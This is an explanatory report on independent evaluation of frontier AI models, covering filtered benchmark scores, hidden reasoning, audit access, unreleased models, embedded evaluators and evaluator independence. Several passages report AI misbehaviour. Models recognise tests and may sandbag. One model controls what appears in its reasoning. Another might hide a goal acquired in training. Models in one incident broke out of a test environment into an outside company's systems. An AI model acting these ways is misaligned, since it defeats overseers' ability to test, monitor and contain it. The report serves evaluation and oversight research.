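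Chance error widens the range further. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 3.5 points, at the lower end and 3.1 points at the upper end. With two standard errors on each side, the model's score on an endless supply of similar questions could be from about 53% to 81%.

An evaluator may be able to narrow the range with other evidence. If the weaker fallback model gets 18 of the blocked questions right, the stronger model would probably do at least as well, so its true score is more likely to be between 69% and 75%. The lower bound is only an assumption, because a model that is stronger overall can still be worse at a particular subject.

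### How the hubs scored Fable

Independent evaluators had to choose between these scores when Fable 5 came out. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, describes what four of them did.

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with fallback turned on and published a single combined score. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, with fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company did the same for Fable 5.1 in September and reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The first percentage is a share of tasks and the second is a share of tokens, so they don't show that the filters became half as strict.

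Vals AI published one set of scores for Fable 5 with fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The model's score on the overall index was 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 93.18% with fallback, ranking second, and 55.56% without, ranking 94th.

Fallback raised Fable 5's GPQA-Diamond score from 55.56% by 37.6 points, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the answers. Fable 5 therefore answered at most 62.4% of the questions and got at least 89% of those right. Its rank of 94th largely reflects the filters and is almost no guide to the model's knowledge of science.

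Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long agent tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 stepped in. This took some work because Anthropic's Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for GPT-5.5. Across all tasks, including those in which Opus 4.8 stepped in, Fable 5's pass rate was 22.0% and GPT-5.5's was 24.0%.

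GPT-5.5 scored about the same on the full set of tasks as on those left after filtering. If the filters had removed mostly hard tasks, it should have done noticeably better on the remaining ones, so an easier selection probably didn't raise Fable 5's 22.8% by much.

The fourth evaluator, the ARC Prize Foundation, declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's new data retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

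All of these scores also depend on when the models were tested. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shortly after launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a method of bypassing the safeguards had prompted US export controls, and that the models returned on 1 July with a new filter. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The fallback model for biology has also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Fable 5's GPQA-Diamond score from June could therefore be badly out of date by September under either of Vals AI's methods, even if the model itself has not changed.

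An evaluator who publishes a score for a filtered product should also report the number of blocked answers in each subject, any fallback model, and the date. Readers can then work out whichever score they need.

### What else the interface withholds

A public API can also hide how the model reached its answer. Fable writes out its reasoning before it replies, but customers can see only a summary. If a customer asks the model to copy its reasoning into the reply, a filter may block the request, and this category of request has no fallback.

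The filter against copying reasoning can block evaluators' prompts by accident. Anthropic lists the kinds of prompt that usually trigger it, including those that ask for a scratchpad section before the answer or a "reasoning" field in structured output. Evaluators have written prompts like these for years because they raised older models' scores. An evaluator who runs an old harness on a new Claude model could get many refusals on harmless questions, and would have to pay for them. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation of the answer instead.

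An evaluator who can't see a model's full reasoning has trouble telling why it succeeded or failed. A model can give the same final answer whether it recalls a published solution or works the problem out. Someone who saw only o3-mini's final answers, for example, couldn't have told how long it had reasoned in OpenAI's high-scoring FrontierMath run.

Some APIs also withhold token probabilities, and APIs for closed models don't offer activations. Anthropic's hacking filter relies on activations, so the company decides which requests to block based partly on evidence that customers can't examine.

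### Whether query access is enough for an audit

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send queries can't examine a model thoroughly, for several reasons. The auditor can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so good results on those are weak evidence about the rest. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, so a model that would readily give dangerous help looks safe as long as a filter is in place. Explanations drawn from a model's answers are often unreliable too, because the model may not describe its own workings correctly.

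An auditor testing Fable only through the public API would find that it can't hack, because a filter separate from the model blocks it. That finding is true of the product, but the auditor couldn't discover that the weights can turn nearly every crash in Anthropic's Firefox test into a working attack. The audit would therefore give no warning of what could happen if the filter failed or someone stole the weights.

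Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access would let auditors read activations, train the model further and search systematically for inputs that make it fail. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, would let auditors study the training data, the documentation and the developer's internal test results. They also ask auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how much weight to give an audit that finds no problems.

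Much useful measurement can be done through a public API. If a model solves a hard problem there, evaluators know it has at least that much capability, even if they can't see how it works internally. Failure is much weaker evidence of a model's maximum capability, because it may come from a filter, a poor prompt or a small token budget. A buyer comparing products can work with minimums, but a government that wants assurance that a model can't help build a weapon needs a maximum.

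Developers also object on security grounds, because each additional person with access to the weights increases the risk of a leak, and leaked weights can't be recalled. Casper and colleagues respond that auditors don't need their own copy. Developers could let auditors run their methods through an interface that never releases the weights, or have them work on site under a confidentiality agreement. These arrangements lower the risk, but the developer still decides who gets access.

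More fundamentally, auditors might not be able to make good use of the access. Methods for interpreting activations are still immature, and nobody can yet list a model's abilities by inspecting its weights. This weakens the case for giving auditors activations more than the case for letting them train the model further, which researchers already do to bring out abilities in open-weight models. Much of what outsiders lack is simpler, namely a version of the product with its filters off and a full record of the model's reasoning. An auditor could learn a great deal from these without access to the weights.

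### When a model recognises a test

Hidden reasoning matters most when a model may have noticed that it is being tested. The model might then behave better than usual on a safety test. On a test of dangerous abilities, it might hold back, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models now very often consider that they might be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), tracks several properties that help people supervise AI agents and concludes that many are weakening, some faster than expected.

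A model that often suspects it is being tested can tell tests from real work only if it has that suspicion less often with ordinary customers. If it suspected a test in 96% of tests and 90% of real jobs, its suspicion would carry almost no information. If the rate in real jobs were 4%, its suspicion would usually be right, and its behaviour in tests could be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Measuring the rate in real jobs takes a large sample of real conversations with the reasoning included, which only the developer has.

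Outsiders also have trouble measuring how often a model's reasoning identifies a task as a possible test. The reasoning may include a remark that the task looks artificial, even if the answer doesn't mention it. A customer sees only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit the remark. Asking the model afterwards whether the task looked like a test produces a new answer, which may not match its original reasoning.

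Full reasoning text would help show whether a model recognised a test, but it might not settle the question. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and a model with that skill could recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, and also uses the model's activations in its assessment.

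None of this is necessarily a serious problem for an ordinary benchmark. GPQA-Diamond looks like an exam, but a model that recognises it has no obvious reason to answer badly. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of sandbagging. The concern is greater for tests of dangerous abilities, because a model might expect a high score to lead to restrictions.

An evaluator with only a public API can still check whether a model answers differently when it recognizes a test. They can give the model the same tasks twice, once presented as a benchmark and once as everyday work, and compare the scores. A clear gap would show that the presentation matters. If there is no gap, either recognizing a test doesn't change the model's scores or the model recognized both versions as tests, and the evaluator can't tell which without seeing its reasoning.

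### Terms, accounts and researcher protection

An evaluator must also accept the developer's conditions. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept all requests to Fable, Mythos and any later models of similar ability for 30 days, including requests sent through other cloud companies. Anthropic says the data will help it detect attacks spread over many requests. It promises not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The ARC Prize Foundation objected to this policy and held back its private questions. Other evaluators did the same, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

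Anthropic's commercial terms restrict customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company enforces this partly through the filter on advanced AI development, which covers tasks such as designing AI chips and building systems that train a model across many machines. These tasks particularly interest forecasters studying how soon AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine learning work can trigger the filter, so evaluators who include such tasks will probably have some requests blocked.

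The rules have become stricter for distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter against it, citing large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for competing models in authoritarian countries. At first, Opus 4.8 answered the requests this filter caught. Anthropic now blocks outright any attempt to extract the model's reasoning, and charges for the request even if the model produced no output. A large benchmark run can look a little like distillation, since both send thousands of varied, difficult questions and save every answer, so these measures may also affect independent evaluators.

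Identity and location checks prevent some evaluators from testing a model at all. In 2025, OpenAI began asking some API customers for government identification before letting them use certain advanced models. That September, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned from regions it doesn't serve, such as China, even if the companies are based elsewhere. American evaluators can download and test Chinese models, but many Chinese evaluators can't check American companies' claims about their models. Identity checks also make it harder to repeat a test through an independent account, as Artificial Analysis does.

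Researchers who study misuse can lose their accounts because their requests can look the same as an attacker's. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow set rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them a fair way to appeal. Many companies already make similar promises to security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software.

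Developers can object that attackers would claim to be researchers too. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants, so that developers wouldn't be choosing their own critics. Anthropic's verification programmes already do some vetting, but their purpose is to let approved organisations use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work, and Anthropic decides who qualifies. A safe harbour would protect researchers the developer hadn't chosen, including those whose results it might not like.

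## What cannot be measured before release

Outsiders usually can't test a model at all before its release, although the company's own staff may have been using it for weeks or months. After release, safeguards hide part of what the model can do.

### From training to published weights

Until a model is publicly released, its developer decides who can test it. Some outsiders do get early access. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it launched in 2023. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tested the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could read their full reasoning.

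| Stage | Who can test the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, and evaluators it lets into the training run | OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 |
| Internal use | Employees, and evaluators the developer invites | METR's tests at four companies, 16 February to 16 March 2026 |
| Testing before launch | Chosen evaluators, for anything from a few days to more than 20 working days | OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 |
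| Limited release | Selected customers and evaluators | Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 |
| Public API | Anyone who can open an account | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 October 2026 |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro, promised by 4 November 2026 |

The later waits are easy to measure. For example, K3.1 Pro's API opened 11 days before the deadline for its weights, and o3's preview came about four months before its release. The earlier waits are harder to measure because companies rarely announce when employees start using a model.

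A chart of Anthropic's models that METR published in November 2026 allows a rough estimate of how much better the unreleased versions were than the public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unreleased versions had the same dates as public models and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so this lead was worth about three weeks of progress. The estimate assumes that each pair came from the same underlying model, and it does not show how long Anthropic had used the unreleased versions.

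### What outsiders missed in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

The mathematicians didn't need access to the model to check its proof, but nobody can work out from one proof how often the model succeeds. Suppose it can solve 1% of problems of this difficulty. If OpenAI tries it on 100 of them, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A model that solves half of them would also produce a proof. To tell these models apart, an outsider would need to know how many problems OpenAI had tried, or to run the model on a new set.

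On 28 October, when Google was offering Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, the model took first place on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a third party. It scored nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon. Evaluators without an invitation couldn't repeat the test, and if they had relied on models on general sale, they would have underestimated Google's best score by nine points.

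Even when a developer gives evaluators early access, the public may not see the findings until weeks later. METR published its report on the four companies' internal models on 19 May, nine weeks after the testing period ended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and much other unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

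### Dating a capability by its first public score

Forecasters often date a capability by the first public score that shows it. This makes the date late by however long the developer waited before releasing the model. Because waits vary, they can also distort the estimated pace of progress, which would be correct if every wait were the same length.

Suppose a company's models reach one level of ability internally on 1 January and a higher level on 1 July. If the company releases the first model after one month and the second after four, the public scores appear on 1 February and 1 November, nine months apart instead of six. If the wait instead shrinks from four months to one, the scores appear on 1 May and 1 August, three months apart. Progress then looks twice as fast as it was because the company released the second model after a shorter wait.

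Outside evaluators cannot measure unreleased models through public APIs or open weights. This matters little to buyers, who can use only released models, but it matters more to someone forecasting how soon AI will speed up AI research, because developers can use their unreleased models for that work. It also limits international comparisons. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind compares released models, so the gap between the best internal US and Chinese models could be longer or shorter.

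METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much unreleased models can change a trend. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewing scores for released and unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

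Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation harder to defend. He reports that including the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This change is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

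Outsiders had seen some of the acceleration. The blog thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, so Anthropic may simply have got the same boost later. The unreleased models add evidence about what happened after the initial change, but they don't establish what caused it.

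### A trend only OpenAI could measure

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a kind of measurement that outsiders couldn't have made. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. The result is called a base model. Its loss on a test text of N tokens is

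L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached 0.732. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 48% for the unreleased model.

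A customer can't reproduce these figures. OpenAI sells models that have been through further training, which changes their token probabilities, and the test text comes from the company's private code. Anyone can calculate the loss of an open-weight base model on their own text. But two developers' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and correct for differences in how their models divide it into tokens.

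Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, leaving out the unreleased one, and found that the slope changed in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

A forecast depends heavily on the choice of slope. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach that range in 2.5 to 4 months at the newer rate, and in about 1.5 to 2.5 years at the older one. Without OpenAI's data, forecasters wouldn't have known that the loss had started falling faster.

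The newer rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the change. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up, and the loss will fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research. The data cover only 13 models over four years, which is probably too few to distinguish a burst from a lasting trend.

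METR also plotted the models by release date, so the wait before release affects this trend too. A shorter wait would make the line steeper, but it couldn't explain most of the change. At the newer rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would take more than five years at the older rate.

A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into better benchmark scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note from 5 December about why two capability indices show no similar break in trend. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Kaplan, who also published Anthropic's own loss curve, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which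 comes later in training.

Pachocki and Kaplan, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, are interested in loss partly as a basis for limits on development. Pachocki proposes that each company promise not to go below a certain loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Outsiders would need a way to check the figures, since a company could break its promise with a model nobody else had seen.

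### Evaluators inside the companies

The main proposed remedy is to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, makes the case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that testing the final version shortly before launch is too late, for three reasons:

- Some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release.
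- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use.
- Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes their behaviour in a final test harder to interpret.

Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. It happened much earlier in development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it.

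In an earlier essay, *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo explains what an evaluator might see during training. A model might develop its own goal and later learn to hide it. An evaluator who tests checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, might detect the goal before then. With more access, the evaluator could also examine the training data for rewards that encouraged the behaviour, and review how the developer responded to warning signs, since repeated fixes might teach the model to hide bad reasoning rather than stop it. Apollo thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this.

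The argument for early access is simpler for capabilities. An evaluator who can run an internal model can test it on the same benchmarks as a public one and record the date. If the evaluator could publish the score, it would fill the gap in a forecaster's data.

#### The September pledges

Several companies promised this kind of access in September 2026. On 12 September, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish their findings. Ten days later, OpenAI's plans were less specific. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said evaluators might come into its offices for the most sensitive work, and that it named no partners.

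Between those announcements, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, whose own benchmarks rely largely on public access. The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent of the company and have full editorial control.
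- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for specific reasons, such as security or privacy.
- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

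OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. The principles would give developers time to fix problems before an evaluator published them, and would let developers request redactions, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

The following month, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired wrote to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they feared that the company might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so that work didn't end.

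### What OpenAI's agreements allow

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and two of the evaluators have published their own accounts.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data |
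| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging a training run, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | The internal workings of models |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with full reasoning, at least one of them internal-only |

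Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

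Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit, under which Transluce may test an internal-only model but can publish results only for released ones. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sends. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

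These terms fall short of the Forum's conditions and Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

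The agreements also focus on alignment and safeguards rather than capabilities, so they could reveal a great deal about whether OpenAI's unreleased models are safe without giving forecasters any benchmark scores.

### Access and evidence

Another difficulty is that an evaluator may see a great deal and still be unable to show readers enough to judge the conclusion. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), an article from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, is about how to make sure that the access companies have promised produces useful results.

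METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important redactions as well as it could. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment about which was right. Other evaluators can rerun a disputed test when a model is available through a public API.

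Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would show competitors where the company stood, but published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Early testing can also delay a launch if the evaluator needs the finished model.

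Apollo suggests ways to reduce the risk of leaks and delay. Some secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk, so evaluators can work on the developer's machines, with limits on how much they can copy out. A new training method may be short enough to remember, so companies would have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect it, as they already do with financial auditors. A first project could use an old training run, whose secrets are worth less to competitors. Evaluators would cause less delay if they worked alongside training instead of waiting for the final version.

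Evaluators who use a public API need no special permission and can usually publish whatever they find, but they can't start until the model is released. Evaluators working inside the company can start months earlier if it agrees, but the company then also has a say in what the public learns. In METR's study of four companies' internal models, any participant could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, so readers of the report can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left.

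## How independent the measurements are of developers and of one another

Evaluators outside the AI companies can still depend on them for income, free use of models or early access. They can also depend on one another. If five websites report the same score for a model, they may have sent the same questions to the same API or copied the figure from a single source. Readers need to check both kinds of independence, because an evaluator with no ties to any developer can still repeat other evaluators' mistakes.

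### What developers buy

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that Arena's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple its December figure. Arena earns this money by selling AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how its visitors judge models. Customers pay for what they use, so a developer unhappy with its ranking could easily stop spending.

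Paying Arena doesn't buy a developer votes, but Arena decides how often to show each model, which corrections to apply and when to retire a model, and these decisions can affect the ranking. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an analyst's note, counts more than 300 private pre-release tests alongside more than 400 publicly ranked models, and argues that this overlap looks like a conflict of interest even if the scoring is sound. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* gives a commercial reason for Arena to stay neutral, which is that developers pay because people trust the ranking, so selling places would ruin the product. This probably deters blatant favouritism more than it deters small choices that nobody would notice. No published evidence shows that paying customers rank higher, but to test for this, an outsider would need to know who pays and how much.

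Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to AI developers and other companies, starting at $3,000 a quarter. Its services include "AI Launch Support", which offers performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation" for a product launch, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). It tests models from independent accounts, which co-founder George Cameron called a "mystery shopper policy" on the podcast Latent Space. This guards against developers giving it special treatment, but not against Artificial Analysis favouring a customer, for example through its choice of benchmarks. When it replaced one test with another, OpenAI's coding agent moved ahead of Anthropic's. The change had a good technical reason and nothing suggests that a customer asked for it, but it shows how much a developer can gain from the choice of benchmarks.

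Epoch AI is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. Its *Our funding* page lists about $48 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, whose models it ranks, and its work for Google DeepMind and xAI included model evaluations. Epoch discloses the size of its large donations but not what these companies paid, so readers can't tell how much of its income comes from developers. It also holds AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio. Epoch promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

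### Free use and early access

Testing has become expensive enough to make free credits attractive. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that the price of evaluating reasoning models is straining the budgets of startups and academic laboratories. A company that pays for the requests, as OpenRouter did for Epoch's comparison of providers, can influence which models an evaluator tests and how many times, and it can stop paying, though it can't easily change a score.

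Funding from a donor with no model to sell is safer than funding from a developer. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for computing. At the prices Shi and colleagues listed, the grant would pay to run their five agent benchmarks once on roughly 105 to 220 models.

Developers choose which evaluators get early access, and that access brings evaluators attention on launch day. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director worried that confidentiality agreements for early-access work could stop Epoch from sharing what it learned. Epoch has since tested several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and, according to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview.

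Early access to GPT-5.4 evidently didn't prevent Epoch AI from criticizing it. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* announced the record, but added that the Pro version had solved none of a separate set of open research problems. It also disclosed that the model appeared to have solved one hard problem with a shortcut from a 2011 paper. However, readers can't see whether early access has ever led an evaluator to leave something out.

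### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for and owns the 300 core problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Under the contract, Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but says OpenAI agreed only ahead of the o3 announcement in December. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder without explaining that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

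That came out in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained online that contributing mathematicians had not known of the link, according to Fortune. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised, and Epoch conceded that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The main technical protection was a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, and Epoch was still preparing it when OpenAI announced o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it without a test on the holdout set, according to The Decoder.

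Epoch has since compared how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI has and on problems whose solutions it doesn't have. The table combines the results of this comparison with those in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest set of problems.

| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
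|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

A model that had memorised the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI could see, but on Tier 4 all three models did worse on them. The three results aren't independent of one another, because the models attempted the same 48 problems and the hidden ones may be easier.

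On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. The standard error of that 10-point difference is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53), or 7.5 points. Chance could explain the difference, as Epoch concluded, but so could a real advantage of up to about 25 points. Testing a rival's models on both groups would help to identify the cause, because if Anthropic's models showed the same gap, the likely reason would be that the first group is easier.

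The comparison can't reveal an advantage that raises both scores equally. OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, including those whose solutions Epoch withholds, so it could favour training methods that work well on this style of problem. However, a model doesn't need such an advantage to get a top score. When Epoch released its corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, although only OpenAI had privileged access to problems.

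Epoch AI acknowledged in 2025 that this exclusive access "has diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. It promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access. For its later *FrontierMath* benchmark of unsolved problems, Epoch offers the solution-checking programs to anyone for a fee and rules out exclusive deals. OpenAI keeps its access to the original problems.

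### What the measurers share

Evaluators with no commercial ties to developers still rely on the same few benchmarks. Epoch, CAISI and Vals AI all run GPQA-Diamond. If its 198 questions suit one company's models, all three will overrate those models, however carefully each runs the test. Epoch and CAISI also both run SWE-bench Verified, which has faulty hidden tests.

For a closed model, every outside evaluator also depends on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners. Several hubs publish on launch day, when provider faults are most common, so one bad configuration can lower the scores they all report. Epoch and CAISI both use the Inspect harness. A shared open-source harness makes results easier to compare and gives more people a reason to look for bugs, but any bug they miss affects everyone who uses it.

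The organisations have personal and financial links too. Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research. Epoch has built a software benchmark with METR and advised the British ministry that houses AISI. The investor Nat Friedman paid for FrontierMath's pilot, and Artificial Analysis lists him among its backers. These links may lead measurers to think alike, but sharing questions and servers can lead more directly to the same errors.

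### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The scores behind Epoch's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), come from three kinds of source, listed in Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*:

| Who produced the scores | Number of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 13 | FrontierMath, GPQA-Diamond, MirrorCode, SWE-bench Verified |
| Other organisations' leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI-2, ExploitBench, Humanity's Last Exam, METR Time Horizons |
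| The models' developers | 14 | Cybench, HellaSwag, MMLU |

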